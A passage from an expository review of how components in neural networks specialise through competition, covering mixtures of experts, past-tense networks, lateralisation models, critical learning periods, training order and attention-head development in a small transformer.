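hᵢ = pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−½‖d − oⱼ‖²).

The quantity hᵢ is expert i's share of the learning on that case. It equals the gate's weight for that expert, adjusted for how close the expert came to the target compared with the others.

Suppose, in an invented case, that the target is 3, expert A outputs 1.5 and expert B outputs 1. A is slightly better, missing by 1.5 where B misses by 2. If the gate gives each a weight of 0.5, the blend is 1.25 and misses by 1.75. The gradients on the two outputs have these sizes:

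| Error measure | Expert A (better) | Expert B (worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Blended error | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Expected error | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Log error | 1.06 | 0.59 |

Only comparisons within a row matter, because changing the learning rate would rescale the whole row. The blended error gives both experts equally large gradients, while the expected error gives the worse expert a larger one. Under the log error, A's share is 0.71 and B's is 0.29, so A receives 1.8 times as much gradient even though its error is smaller.

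The gate then increases A's advantage. Under the log error, the gate's raw score for each expert changes in proportion to hᵢ − pᵢ, which pushes A's weight up from 0.5 towards 0.71. Once that weight reaches 0.6, A's share of the learning on the same case is 0.78, even if neither expert has changed. A small lead can grow in this way, and developmental theorists suppose that something similar happens between brain areas.

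However, the better expert doesn't always learn faster. Jacobs and colleagues claim that it does at the start of training, when the gate treats all experts alike and every expert's error is greater than 1. If A's error were only 0.2 and B's were 0.4, their shares would be nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49, and B would receive almost twice as much gradient because its error is twice as large. So the experts need to separate while their errors are still large.

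Jacobs and colleagues tested the system on four vowels spoken by 75 people. Each recording consisted of the frequencies of the vowel's two lowest resonances. The vowels formed two pairs that were hard to tell apart, and each expert could draw only one straight line between classes. At first the gate gave the experts equal weight, and they all moved towards the line that would be best for a single expert handling all four vowels. Then some experts began to receive more error from one pair of vowels than from the other, and their lines moved apart. In one run with eight experts, one specialised in one pair and two shared the other.

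The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks of similar size, roughly 1,100 compared with 2,200 to 2,400. Every system reached 90% accuracy on new speakers, so on this task the division of labour improved only the speed of learning. In every run with four or eight experts, competition produced only two or three specialists, and the other experts went unused because their gate weights fell to practically zero.

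### Faces, objects and a difference in input

Dailey, Cottrell and Padgett (1997), in *A Mixture of Experts Model Exhibiting Prosopagnosia*, used the same design to test whether a face specialist could emerge without being built in. Prosopagnosia is a difficulty in recognising faces, usually after brain damage. Their network had two experts with the same structure. The network had to tell 12 people's faces apart, but only had to sort 36 objects into cups, books and cans.

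One expert tended to specialise in faces and the other in objects, but the separation was weak. To produce it, the researchers first trained each expert on ten randomly chosen images, because otherwise the experts would have performed too similarly for the gate to distinguish them. The result also depended heavily on the learning rates. If the gate learned too slowly, its weights stayed near 0.5, and if it learned too fast, it tended to assign every image to one expert. The researchers tried 270 combinations of settings and kept the one for which the gate's weights varied most from image to image. Competition can therefore separate nearly identical experts, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the settings that divided the images most sharply.

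Their measure may also exaggerate the split. They averaged the gate's weights over ten runs, taking from each run the expert with the higher weight for faces. That expert's average weight for faces would exceed 0.5 even if the two experts differed only by chance.

The damage tests provide separate evidence of specialisation. Removing connections from the face expert sharply reduced face recognition, while object recognition fell slowly. Damage to the object expert had the opposite effect, though a milder one. When the researchers disabled the object expert completely, the face expert still classified 62% of the objects correctly. With the face expert disabled instead, the object expert recognised 19% of the faces, compared with about 8% for guessing among 12 people. Dailey and colleagues suggest that the face expert had learned about objects early in training, before the gate began to favour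 either expert. It also helped that sorting objects into three classes was easy.

In a further study, *Task and Spatial Frequency Effects on Face Specialization*, Dailey and Cottrell gave the two components different inputs. One received mostly low spatial frequencies, which carry the coarse layout of an image, and the other mostly high ones, which carry fine detail. Each component now had a hidden layer of 15 units. They compared this arrangement with a control in which both components received all frequencies, and trained the network from 20 random starts in each condition.

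When the network had to identify individual faces, the low-frequency component very consistently won the competition to process them. Damaging it greatly reduced face identification and affected object recognition much less, while damaging the high-frequency component impaired object recognition and left face identification high. No other combination of task and input produced such a strong split. Spatial frequency had less influence on which component was chosen when the network had to identify individual cups or cans, and least when it had to identify individual books. Competition and a difference in input therefore produced a strong split only when the task made that difference useful.

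The control condition is hard to interpret because Dailey and Cottrell averaged the gate's weights for module 1 and module 2 over the 20 runs. If module 1 became the face specialist in ten runs and module 2 in the other ten, both averages would be near 0.5 even if every run had produced a perfect specialist. Similar averages could therefore mean either that the modules hardly specialised or that the module specialising in faces varied randomly between runs. The earlier study is better evidence for weak specialisation, because it identified the face expert separately in each run and still reported no strong separation.

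Dailey and Cottrell conclude that the brain doesn't need an innate module for faces. Their network developed a double dissociation without one, which supports the claim that such a module isn't necessary for the dissociation. But they did build in a gate and the separation of coarse from fine information. They suggest that infants' blurry early vision could create a similar bias towards coarse information, but they didn't test this in the simulation.

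### Competing for inputs, errors and outputs

In a mixture of experts, the gate affects both which expert learns and which expert determines the answer. Thomas and Richardson separate these effects and distinguish three kinds of competition.

In *input competition*, each component receives only the cases it is supposed to learn. The brain's wiring could arrange this, or a gatekeeper could identify each case and send it to the right component. Fodor objected that such a gatekeeper would itself have to be a powerful general-purpose mechanism. For the English past tense, for example, it would have to identify "go" as irregular before either component had processed it, which is difficult because regular and irregular verbs often sound alike.

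In *update competition*, two components contribute to the same output and learn from the same error, which is the difference between that output and the target. Once the faster component produces the right answer, no error remains for the slower one to learn from, so its contribution stays at the level it has reached.

In *output competition*, every component produces an answer, but the system uses only the one that seems best. The system therefore needs a way to compare answers without access to the correct one. The other components may still be able to do the task, even though their answers have no effect.

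Thomas and Richardson classify the mixture of experts as a combination of update and output competition.

### Update competition by hand

An invented example, not taken from Thomas and Richardson's simulations, shows how update competition divides a task. Routes A and B each have one weight, and the network's output is the sum of the two weights. Both weights start at 0, and the target output is 1. At every step, A's weight changes by 0.4 times the remaining error and B's by 0.1 times, so A learns four times as fast.

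| Step | A | B | Output | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

The error halves at each step, and the weights settle at 0.8 and 0.2. B stops at 0.2 only because the shared error has vanished. If B had trained alone, it would have passed 0.9 by step 22 and continued towards 1. Setting A to zero in the finished network lowers the output from 1 to 0.2, and setting B to zero lowers it to 0.8. These drops measure how much the finished network depends on each route, not how much either route could have learned.

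With only one task, this is an unequal split rather than specialisation. If we add a second task, with a separate weight for each route, and B learns it four times as fast as A, then removing A would take away 0.8 on the first task and 0.2 on the second. Removing B would do the reverse, which is a double dissociation. But if A learned four times as fast as B on both tasks, it would end up with 0.8 of each, making it the more important route but not a specialised one. Update competition therefore produces specialists only if different components have the advantage on different tasks.

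The final shares also have the same 4 to 1 ratio as the learning rates. In a mixture of experts, the gate can turn a small lead into a larger one, but there is no gate here, so A's advantage does not grow. This may help explain why update competition alone tends to produce only partial specialisation, though larger networks may behave differently from these two weights.

The arrangement resembles the blended error, under which each expert corrects the error the others leave. Jacobs and colleagues call that cooperation, while Thomas and Richardson call the effect competition, though they add that it encourages cooperation. Both descriptions fit, because the routes produce the answer together, and whenever one reduces the error, the other has less to learn from.

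### Six versions of a past-tense network

Thomas and Richardson tested combinations of the three kinds of competition in a network that turned English verbs into their past tense. The task suits the question because psychologists have long disagreed about whether regular and irregular verbs rely on separate mechanisms, as Steven Pinker proposed, or on a single system, as David Rumelhart and James McClelland proposed.

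The network had two routes from 90 input units to 100 output units. The *direct* route was a single layer of weights. The *indirect* route passed through a hidden layer of 20 units (100 in some versions) and could learn relations too complex for a single layer. Of the 508 training items, 410 followed the regular pattern, as in "part" and "parted". The other 98 were exceptions of three types, which departed from that pattern to different degrees. The researchers also tested the network on 410 new regular items to see whether it had learned the rule.

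Under input competition, the direct route trained only on regular items and the indirect route only on exceptions. Under update competition, both routes trained together on the shared error. Under output competition, the more confident route determined the answer. Each target was a string of zeros and ones, so a route counted as more confident the closer its outputs were to exact zeros and ones. For example, outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 would count as more confident than 0.8 and 0.2, whether or not they were right.

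Three kinds of competition, each present or absent, give eight combinations. Two of these make no sense, because a route that doesn't receive an item cannot contribute to the shared error on it. The other six gave these results:

| Input | Update | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Pre-specified modules |
| Yes | No | No | Failed to learn the task |
| No | Yes | Yes | Failed to learn the task |
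| No | Yes | No | Emergent specialisation |
| No | No | Yes | Redundancy |
| No | No | No | Redundancy |

Update competition alone produced emergent specialisation. To measure it, Thomas and Richardson removed half the connections in one route at a time and compared the damage. Regular items depended more on the direct route, and the two less regular types of exception more on the indirect route. The exceptions closest to the regular pattern depended on both about equally. No type of item depended entirely on one route. The two routes had different structures from the start, so the experiment does not show that update competition can separate identical components.

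Twenty hidden units were enough for this version. With 100, the network still specialised only partly, but the indirect route became dominant. The redundant versions needed 100 hidden units, presumably because the indirect route had to learn the whole task alone. Sharing the task therefore required fewer units, although the results don't show how many fewer, because only two sizes were tested. Thomas and Richardson also report that no specialisation appeared when they severely damaged both routes before training. The network needed both routes to get any of the task right, so neither could specialise in part of it.

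The network with pre-specified modules learned the task only when it had 100 hidden units and the researchers multiplied the indirect route's confidence by 200, a figure they found by searching. The indirect route had two layers of weights to train, so its outputs were further from exact zeros and ones. Without the correction, the direct route often won with a confident wrong answer even when the indirect route had the right one. The researchers acknowledge that a network might learn such a correction for itself. They also cite work by Calabretta and colleagues in which pre-specified modules did better than the alternative, in a network with separate outputs for what an object was and where it was. The difficulty may therefore come from making two modules share an output.

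One of the networks that failed used input competition alone. Each of its two routes had learned its own items in isolation, so they interfered with each other when both contributed to the same output. The network that combined update and output competition failed because its routes had learned to produce answers jointly, and neither could produce one by itself.

That second failure seems to conflict with the success of the mixture of experts, which combines the same two kinds of competition. A difference in training probably explains this. Jacobs and colleagues required each expert to produce the whole answer throughout training, and their gate could adjust its weights gradually. Thomas and Richardson trained the routes to share the work and then used only one at a time.

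In the redundant network with output competition, the indirect route determined the answer for all the exceptions and 90% of the regular training items, but only half of the new regular items. The direct route had also trained on every item, so these figures are weak evidence of what it had learned. Judging by them alone would make it seem to matter little except for new words. It was, however, less able than the indirect route to learn the exceptions.

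These results also complicate the choice between innate modules and components with equal potential. Thomas and Richardson point out that if wiring sent images to one component and sounds to another, the two could become strictly separate modules even if both were equally able to learn vision and hearing. A unit moved from one component to the other would then begin to learn the other task. An area's ability to take on a new function therefore doesn't show that its normal role emerged through open competition.

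### Competition without an error signal

Networks can also form specialised regions without being trained on correct answers. Thomas and Richardson showed this with a *self-organising map*, a sheet of units that learns to group similar inputs. For each input, the unit whose weights are closest to it wins. The weights of the winner and its neighbours then move closer to that input, so neighbouring units come to respond to similar inputs.

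The inputs were variations on 58 concepts from eight categories, such as fruit, animals and tools. Each concept was a list of 154 features, including "has legs" and "is food". A sheet of 14 by 14 units formed a separate area for each main category. The researchers then reduced the sheet in steps to 7 by 7 units. A similar arrangement still appeared, with living things always separate from non-living ones. But each unit now responded to more concepts, so the map was worse at distinguishing items within a category. Changing the mix of inputs affected the sizes of the areas. Living things took up 60% of the active units in the normal map, 73% when they made up a larger share of the inputs and 28% when they made up a smaller share.

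Thomas and Richardson draw a parallel with experiments on opossums. Huffman and colleagues removed part of the developing cortex on one side. The areas for vision, hearing and touch kept their normal arrangement on the smaller cortex, but more neurons responded to several senses. When Kahn and Krubitzer interfered with early input from the eyes, the areas for hearing and touch expanded into the region normally used for vision.

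In the simulations, changing the neighbourhood did far more harm than using a smaller sheet. When winners did not share their weight changes with neighbours, only 16 of the 196 units ever responded to an input, and the map lost its regions and most of its ability to distinguish items. When winners shared their changes for only ten passes through the data, just nine units were active and the map could not tell members of a category apart, but its layout still reflected the similarities between categories. Thomas and Richardson conclude from these conditions that disrupted competition destroys both the organisation and the fine distinctions, although the ten-pass version kept some of its organisation.

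It is also doubtful whether this manipulation reduced competition. Without neighbours, the closest unit still wins, but only that unit learns. Its weights move closer to real inputs while the other units keep their random starting weights, so it is likely to win again. The map probably failed because a few early winners kept the others from learning, which sharing with neighbours normally prevents. This explanation is inferred from the learning rule, but it fits the small number of active units. A similar problem seems to have affected the vowel mixtures that left most of their experts unused and the face network whose fast-learning gate tended to send everything to one expert.

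### Specialisation without rivalry

Competition may not be necessary if the components are different enough. Reggia, Goodall and Shkuro (1998), in *Computational Studies of Lateralization of Phoneme Sequence Generation*, trained a model of the brain's two hemispheres to produce the sounds of 50 one-syllable words. The hemispheres were joined by a simulated corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between them. Whichever hemisphere was larger, more excitable or faster to learn readily took on more of the task, and this effect was strongest when the hemispheres strongly inhibited each other. Shevtsova and Reggia, in *A Neural Network Model of Lateralization during Letter Identification*, found the same pattern in a two-hemisphere model that identified letters.

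Both papers treat the effect of inhibition as support for the view that the real corpus callosum is mainly inhibitory. The support is indirect, because a model can show that inhibition would strengthen lateralisation without showing that the brain uses inhibition this way. Each model also had only one task. If a larger hemisphere takes over that task, the function has become localised, but the hemispheres have not specialised in different tasks.

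Reggia and Schulz reviewed several of these models in 2002. According to Thomas and Richardson's summary of the review, the hemispheres could specialise without competing, and even when each excited the other, as long as their settings differed enough. Inhibition made the effect stronger.

"Without competition" here means without inhibitory connections, so update competition could still occur. In a model by Monaghan and Shillcock, one half of the hidden layer had narrow receptive fields and the other half had wide ones. The halves specialised with no explicit mechanism to make them compete, and Thomas and Richardson attribute the specialisation to update competition. By inference, the same could apply to Reggia's models wherever both hemispheres learned from a shared error. Reggia and colleagues describe many of their results as the outcome of a "race to learn".

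*A Computational Model of Lateralization and Asymmetries in Cortical Maps* (Levitan and Reggia, 2000) provides a rough check on the role of update competition because its model has no error signal. Two hemispheres form maps of their input through a rule that strengthens connections between units active at the same time. When the links between them were excitatory or weakly inhibitory, both hemispheres generally formed complete, mirror-image maps. With stronger inhibition, one hemisphere often took over some or all of the map, and the two maps often became complementary. The change between these outcomes was sharp. So without a shared error to create update competition, the hemispheres usually learned redundant maps unless inhibition was strong.

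The comparison is not conclusive, because the models differed in other ways and the 2002 review also covered self-organising networks. But another difference fits the same explanation. A hemisphere that learned faster became dominant in the word model but gained only a temporary advantage in the model without an error signal. With a shared error, an early lead can last because the faster learner removes the error that the slower one would have learned from.

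## Does it matter which component learns first?

A component that learns early can leave little error for the other components to learn from, so a small lead at the start of training can determine which component performs a function at the end. Whether it does depends on how many layers the components have, how large the training steps are, and whether the leading component can fully learn the task. "First" can mean that one component learns faster than another from the same data, or that one task is introduced before the others. In some theories of the brain, it can also mean that plasticity (the capacity to change with experience) fades sooner in some places than in others.

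### A quick route and a capable one

Thomas and Richardson varied the speed of learning in their past-tense network, whose direct and indirect routes shared the work on regular and irregular verbs. The direct route learns faster because it has only one layer of weights to adjust, but it can't learn the irregular verbs by itself.

Most verbs depended on the direct route at first and then moved gradually towards the indirect one. Verbs that occurred more often in training moved sooner. Update competition implies that a fast learner's success stops a slower one from learning, which would make this shift surprising. It probably happened because the direct route never removed all of the error on the exceptions, so the indirect route could still learn from the error that remained. This suggests that the component that learns first keeps its lead only on tasks it can learn completely.

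Thomas and Richardson then multiplied the learning rate of one route by four. This changed the division of labour markedly and could override each route's natural suitability for one type of verb. They call this specialisation by "who gets there first". The specialisation was still only partial, and they point out that speed can have this effect only if each route has at least some ability to process each type of verb.

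The altered networks still learned the whole task and differed from unaltered ones in little more than their uneven or delayed progress. Someone who tested only their performance could easily have missed that they were doing the task by a different route.

### A head start, worked by hand

The two past-tense routes differed in ability as well as speed. This report's own example, which is not a published simulation, isolates the effect of a head start by making two routes equally capable. Routes A and B receive the same input, and the network adds their outputs. Each output is the product of L equal weights, one per layer, so A's output is u = a^L and B's is v = b^L. The target is 1, the remaining error is e = 1 − u − v, and the loss is ½e². A's output starts at 0.02 and B's at 0.01. Training follows *gradient flow*, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

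The rate of change of each weight is the error times the product of the other weights in its route:

da/dt = a^(L−1) × e and db/dt = b^(L−1) × e.

A's output therefore grows at the rate

du/dt = L × u^(2 − 2/L) × e,

and B's follows the same formula with v in place of u. With one layer, the power of u is 0, so both outputs grow equally fast and the gap between them stays at 0.01. With two layers the power is 1, so each output grows in proportion to its size and A remains twice as large as B. With three layers the power is 4/3. A then begins by growing about 2.5 times as fast as B, although it is only twice as large, so the ratio between them rises.

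Dividing da/dt by db/dt cancels the error, and integrating the result gives a quantity that stays constant throughout training. Combined with the requirement that u + v = 1 at the end, it determines the final split:

| Layers | Conserved quantity | Its value | Final output of A | Final output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u − v | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 2 | u ÷ v | 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 1/b − 1/a | 0.958 | 0.876 | 0.124 |

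In the three-layer case, 1/b − 1/a is 0.958 at both the start (4.642 − 3.684) and the end (2.003 − 1.045).

The size of the starting outputs matters too. If both are 100 times smaller, the one-layer split becomes almost exactly even, while the two-layer split does not change because it depends only on the ratio between the starting outputs. The three-layer split becomes 0.994 to 0.006, so removing route B would barely affect performance, even though B is just as capable as A.

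*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) supports the assumption that a route's weights remain equal. It shows that the difference between the squared strengths of the layers within a route stays constant during gradient flow, so layers that start equal stay equal.

A head start can produce specialisation when a network must learn many features, because one pathway may happen to lead on some features and the other on the rest. According to Kleinman and colleagues, *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, by Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, found that deeper networks are more likely to learn a feature in one pathway or the other instead of sharing it between them. Two identical pathways could therefore end up with different roles purely because of their random starting weights, without any domain relevance.

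### Large steps can undo a lead

Real training takes steps of finite size, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that this can reverse the outcome. Their argument rests on *sharpness*, a measure of how strongly the loss curves around a solution. Gradient descent cannot settle at a solution whose sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the step size, because each step overshoots. For two routes with L layers each, the sharpness is

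L × (u^(2 − 2/L) + v^(2 − 2/L)).

In the three-layer example, this formula gives a sharpness of 2.70 for the split of 0.876 to 0.124, and 2.38 for an even split. A step size between about 0.74 and 0.84 would therefore rule out the uneven solution but allow the even one. With two layers, the sharpness is 2 for any split between the routes, so there is no reason to expect large steps to restore the balance.

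Kim and Lee simulated two pathways of 20 layers each. With small steps, the pathway that started slightly ahead took over and kept the whole signal. With larger steps, it also took over at first, but then the error began to oscillate and part of the signal moved to the other pathway. They saw the same change in a small three-layer network with a non-linear function. When the pathways differed in depth, the shallower one learned faster and came to dominate, much as the direct route initially did with verbs, but large steps again spread the signal across both.

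They argue that practical training often uses steps large enough for this to matter. If so, an account based on gradient flow overstates how much a head start contributes to localisation. They have not tested attention heads or mixtures of experts, which they name as the natural next step.

### Why shared pathways learn faster

A route can also get ahead because more tasks use it. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analysed this effect in a *gated deep linear network*. Its layers only multiply and add, but gates can switch layers and connections on or off for each input. The activity of layer v is

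h(v) = g(v) × Σ g(q) W(q) h(source of q),

where the sum covers every connection q that leads into the layer, W(q) holds that connection's weights, and each g is a gate. The researchers chose the gate settings for every input in advance. Any one setting leaves a linear network, which makes the learning equations manageable, but the network as a whole can compute non-linear functions because different inputs open different gates.

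In their main task, the network had M separate groups of input units and M of output units, connected by one hidden pathway. For each example, the gates opened one input group and one output group, so there were M² possible tasks. All required the same underlying mapping from items to their properties.

Under suitable starting conditions, the network learns each input-output pattern independently of the others, so the researchers could replace each large weight matrix with one number per pattern. If B₁ is a pattern's strength in the input and output weights and B₂ its strength in the hidden weights, the equations are

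τ dB₁/dt = (1/M) × B₂B₁ × (S − B₂B₁²D)

τ dB₂/dt = B₁² × (S − B₂B₁²D).

S measures how strongly the pattern links inputs to correct outputs, D measures how much the inputs vary along the pattern, and τ sets the time scale. The expression in brackets is the remaining error. The factor of 1/M appears only in the first equation because every task trains the hidden weights, while only one task in M trains each input or output group. The quantity MB₁² − B₂² stays constant, so when training starts from small weights, the hidden strengths change √M times as much as the others.

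Saxe and colleagues then varied P, the number of tasks that share a hidden pathway. This replaces the factor in the first equation with √P ÷ M², and multiplies the right-hand side of the second by P ÷ M². With ten input and ten output groups, for example, there are 100 tasks. Both factors are 0.01 if every task has its own pathway, but they rise to 0.1 and 1 if all 100 tasks share one. For the same strengths and error, the outer weights then learn 10 times as fast and the hidden weights 100 times as fast.

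When a network has both shared and dedicated pathways, they compete to reduce the same error. The most widely shared pathway tends to reduce most of it first, leaving little for the others to learn. Competition here produces a generalist, which is a problem for any simple theory in which competition leads to specialists. In these simulations, an item's input group could not be identified from its hidden activity. This suggests that ablating hidden units would not selectively affect any one input group, although the input weights would still be specific to each group.

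*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to networks with ReLUs and likewise describes the emergence of "structured mixed selectivity". A unit with mixed selectivity responds to combinations of several variables rather than to just one.

Shared pathways reliably dominated only when training covered at least about 40% of the possible pairings of input and output groups. A similar threshold appeared on image tasks built by rotating pictures and rearranging the labels. The weights also had to start small. Networks with large starting weights learned their training tasks, but they kept separate random representations for each input group and failed on untrained pairings.

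A more basic limit is that all the tasks required the same mapping, so a shared pathway could complete them all. Regular and irregular verbs require partly conflicting mappings. If the component that learns first keeps its lead only on work it can complete, shared components should handle what tasks have in common, and specialised ones should form where the tasks conflict. No study described here directly tests whether both happen together.

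### When the chance to learn runs out

In Shrager and Johnson's *wave of plasticity* model (1996), as Thomas and Richardson describe it, units on one side of a simulated sheet of cortex lose their ability to learn before units on the other side. The late units can use the early units' output as input, so they specialise in more abstract functions. In this model, a component that starts late therefore learns a different function, whereas in the head-start example it learns a smaller share of the same function.

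Thomas and Richardson cite a possible parallel in the brain. Connections between neurons develop first in the auditory cortex, then in Wernicke's area and then in Broca's area. This matches the order in which children recognise speech sounds, understand language and produce it. The match does not show that the timetable causes the specialisation, since the specialisation could cause the timetable, or a third factor could cause both.

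A network can also lose the chance to reassign its components without any scheduled loss of plasticity. Biologists already knew of *critical periods*, early stages in which a temporary deficit causes lasting harm. In the 1960s, for instance, Wiesel and Hubel found that covering one of a young kitten's eyes permanently impaired vision in that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for the same effect in image-recognition networks. They trained the network on blurred images for a set number of epochs (passes through the data), then on sharp images for another 160.

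If the training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error could be up to three times that of a normal network. A blur lasting only 40 epochs did the most harm when it began at around epoch 30, and little or none when it began late in training. Turning the images upside down had no lasting effect, and replacing them with random noise did less damage than blurring them. The effect of blurring persisted when the learning rate stayed constant throughout, so a falling learning rate cannot fully explain it.

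Achille and colleagues measured each layer's Fisher information, which indicates how much small changes to its weights alter the network's output, to see what had changed inside the network. The middle layers mattered most in a normal network, while the top layer mattered most in one trained on blurred images. If the blur ended early, importance moved back to the middle layers, but if it ended late, the distribution hardly changed. This is evidence that early data can determine which layers a network relies on most, but not that the network forms specialised components, because the measure does not separate one task from another.

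Kleinman and colleagues came closer to measuring specialisation. They trained linear networks with two pathways, A and B, and temporarily prevented B from learning. In one experiment, each pathway had four layers of 100 units. When B was blocked for the first 150 epochs, A learned every feature. Blocking B midway through training affected only the features that the network had not yet learned. Blocking it from epoch 750 to 900 had almost no effect, and the two pathways shared the features equally.

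In a further experiment, they blocked B for the first 200 epochs and permanently prevented A from learning one feature. Once the block ended, B learned that feature and none of the others. B's capacity to learn had not declined; its role was narrow because A had already learned the other features. They modelled this on an experiment by Guillery, in which damage to part of the open eye's retina allowed the covered eye to take over the corresponding part of vision.

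Temporary blocks of the same length had a larger effect in deeper networks, as expected from the head-start example. Kleinman and colleagues saw similar effects in networks with non-linear functions. However, these networks were small, with only two pathways, and the experimenters created the delay. In ordinary training, every component can learn from the first step, so any lead must come from the starting weights, the architecture or the data.

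### Changing the order of the data

Researchers can change the order in which tasks arrive without directly favouring any component, but few studies that do this measure specialisation inside the network. Most compare accuracy, stability or the amount of computation used in training. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025), for example, locates critical periods to save computation by dropping computationally intensive training procedures once they stop helping.

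Even the effects on performance are difficult to interpret. A *curriculum*, such as one that moves from easy to difficult examples, often changes which examples the network sees as well as when it sees them. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) compares different sequences of the same examples, and attributes the effects of order to keeping a sequence fixed, not to curricula as such. The survey *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that optimisers, the procedures that update the weights, often carry over a running average of past gradients, and that experiments rarely separate the effect of this average from that of the new order.

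The most informative recent experiment is by Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*. People and small networks learned to sort eight drawings of insects into two classes. A rule based on one feature was correct for six of the drawings, and the other two were exceptions. Each of the 207 networks had 32 hidden units and saw the same 240 trials as one human participant. The exceptions became more common during training in one condition, became rarer in another, and stayed equally frequent in a third. Overall, every drawing appeared equally often in all three conditions.

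Starting with the rule helped the networks learn the exceptions. At the end, 51% of the networks in that condition followed both the rule and its exceptions, compared with 41% when the frequency was constant and 29% when the exceptions came first. Recency explains part of this, because the conditions differed in what the networks had seen last. When the researchers added the same balanced block of trials to the end of every condition, the harm from seeing the exceptions first disappeared, and the benefit of starting with the rule shrank but remained.

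The order also changed the hidden layer. Rubruck and colleagues computed the *participation ratio*, roughly the number of independent dimensions along which the hidden activity varies. It averaged 2.37 in networks that started with the rule and 2.27 in those with a constant mix. The networks that started with the rule also separated the two exceptions more widely, but not the two classes of rule-following drawings. The difference in the ratio is small, and because the ratio describes the whole layer, the difference could come from a few units specialising in the exceptions or from slight changes in all 32 units.

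In a second experiment, the networks first learned a different task. Some learned a one-feature rule, which reduced the ratio to 1.09, while others learned a rule that combined two features, which left it at 2.93. When the networks then learned the original task, starting with its rule improved accuracy on the exceptions by 5.1 percentage points in the first group and 1.8 in the second. Rubruck and colleagues suggest that a network that discards a dimension early has difficulty recovering it, because inactive dimensions produce weak gradients. When they repeated the experiment with fixed hidden weights, the earlier task did not affect the benefit of starting with the rule, so an early task can affect later learning by changing the hidden layer.

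None of these measurements shows whether the order of tasks moves a function from one unit to another. To find out, researchers could train pairs of networks that start from identical weights and differ only in the order of their training examples, then ablate the same units in each and compare the damage. Kleinman and colleagues could tell which pathway had learned each feature because they had built the pathways separately, but in an ordinary hidden layer, researchers would first have to find the relevant units.

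## How do the parts of a language model come to differ during training?

Attention heads are easier to follow than the units of an ordinary hidden layer, because a transformer keeps them separate from the start. Researchers track them by running the same test on every checkpoint of a network, which gives a curve for each head showing when it changed and whether others changed with it. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes the aim as finding out how a circuit (a group of components that together carry out a computation) came to exist, and which other circuits it competed with and replaced. Checkpoints are well suited to the first task but provide much weaker evidence for the second, since two heads can become different without either one affecting the other.

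Much of the detailed evidence comes from one small language model. It has two layers of eight attention heads each, no MLP blocks and about 3 million weights, and it trained for 50,000 steps on a mixture of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. Researchers label its heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so 0:4 is the fifth head in the first layer and 1:6 is the seventh head in the second.

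### A shared starting point

Interactive specialisation predicts that components begin with broad, similar roles. A theorem in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this of a transformer's layers. If an attention-only transformer starts from very small random weights, the weights of every layer stay close to values given by the same formulas early in training. The formulas use only simple statistics of the training text, such as how often one token directly follows another and which tokens tend to appear earlier in the same passage.

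The formulas also imply an order of learning. After s steps at learning rate η, the weights that turn the network's final activity into predictions have grown roughly in proportion to sη. The weights that determine what a layer copies forward have grown in proportion to (sη)², and those that determine which positions it attends to have grown in proportion to (sη)⁴. Because sη is well below 1 in this period, attention patterns take shape last.

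The theorem's guarantee covers only 19 steps for passages of 1,024 tokens, two layers and a learning rate of 0.001, although Im and colleagues report that the match with real weights lasts beyond the early stage. The theorem also describes layers with one attention pattern each, so it doesn't show whether heads within a layer begin alike. The similarity depends partly on assuming tiny starting weights, which leave little room for initial differences.

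### How precisely must a head be set?

To compare attention heads over time, researchers need to reduce each one to a few numbers. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure of how precisely a head's weights must be set to keep the loss low.

If a network has one weight, w, and a loss of w², the values of w with a loss below t lie between −√t and √t, a range of width 2√t. Halving t divides this width by √2, or 2^½, so the local learning coefficient (LLC) is ½. If the loss were w⁴, which is flatter near zero, halving t would divide the width by only 2^¼, and the LLC would be ¼. In the w² example, adding a second weight that mattered as much as the first would raise the LLC to 1, while adding one that didn't affect the loss would leave it at ½.

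In general, for a network with weights w*,

λ(w*) = −lim log₂[vol(t/2) ÷ vol(t)] as t approaches 0,

where vol(t) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within t of the loss at w*. A high LLC means that the weights hold a lot of information, in the sense that many of them need particular values. A low one means that there are many ways to change the weights without doing harm.

Nobody can compute this volume for a transformer, so Wang and colleagues estimate the LLC by disturbing the weights slightly and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

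estimated λ(w*) = nβ × (average loss of the disturbed copies − loss at w*).

Here n is the number of text samples, and β controls how strongly the sampling favours disturbances that keep the loss low. The experiments used nβ = 30, so an average rise in loss of 0.5 nats would give an LLC of 15.

The refined version, λ(w*; V, q′), uses the same definition but varies only the weights in a chosen component V and computes the loss on a chosen set of texts q′. If V is one head and q′ is the ordinary training text, it measures how much information that head holds about the text as a whole. If q′ is instead computer code, it measures how much of the head's precision matters for code.

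Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the network is at a minimum of the loss, which it usually isn't midway through training. They have some confidence in how the estimates rank the heads, but they don't claim that the exact values are accurate. The measure also doesn't show what a head does. A head with a high LLC could hold detailed information about one topic or about hundreds.

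### When the heads diverge

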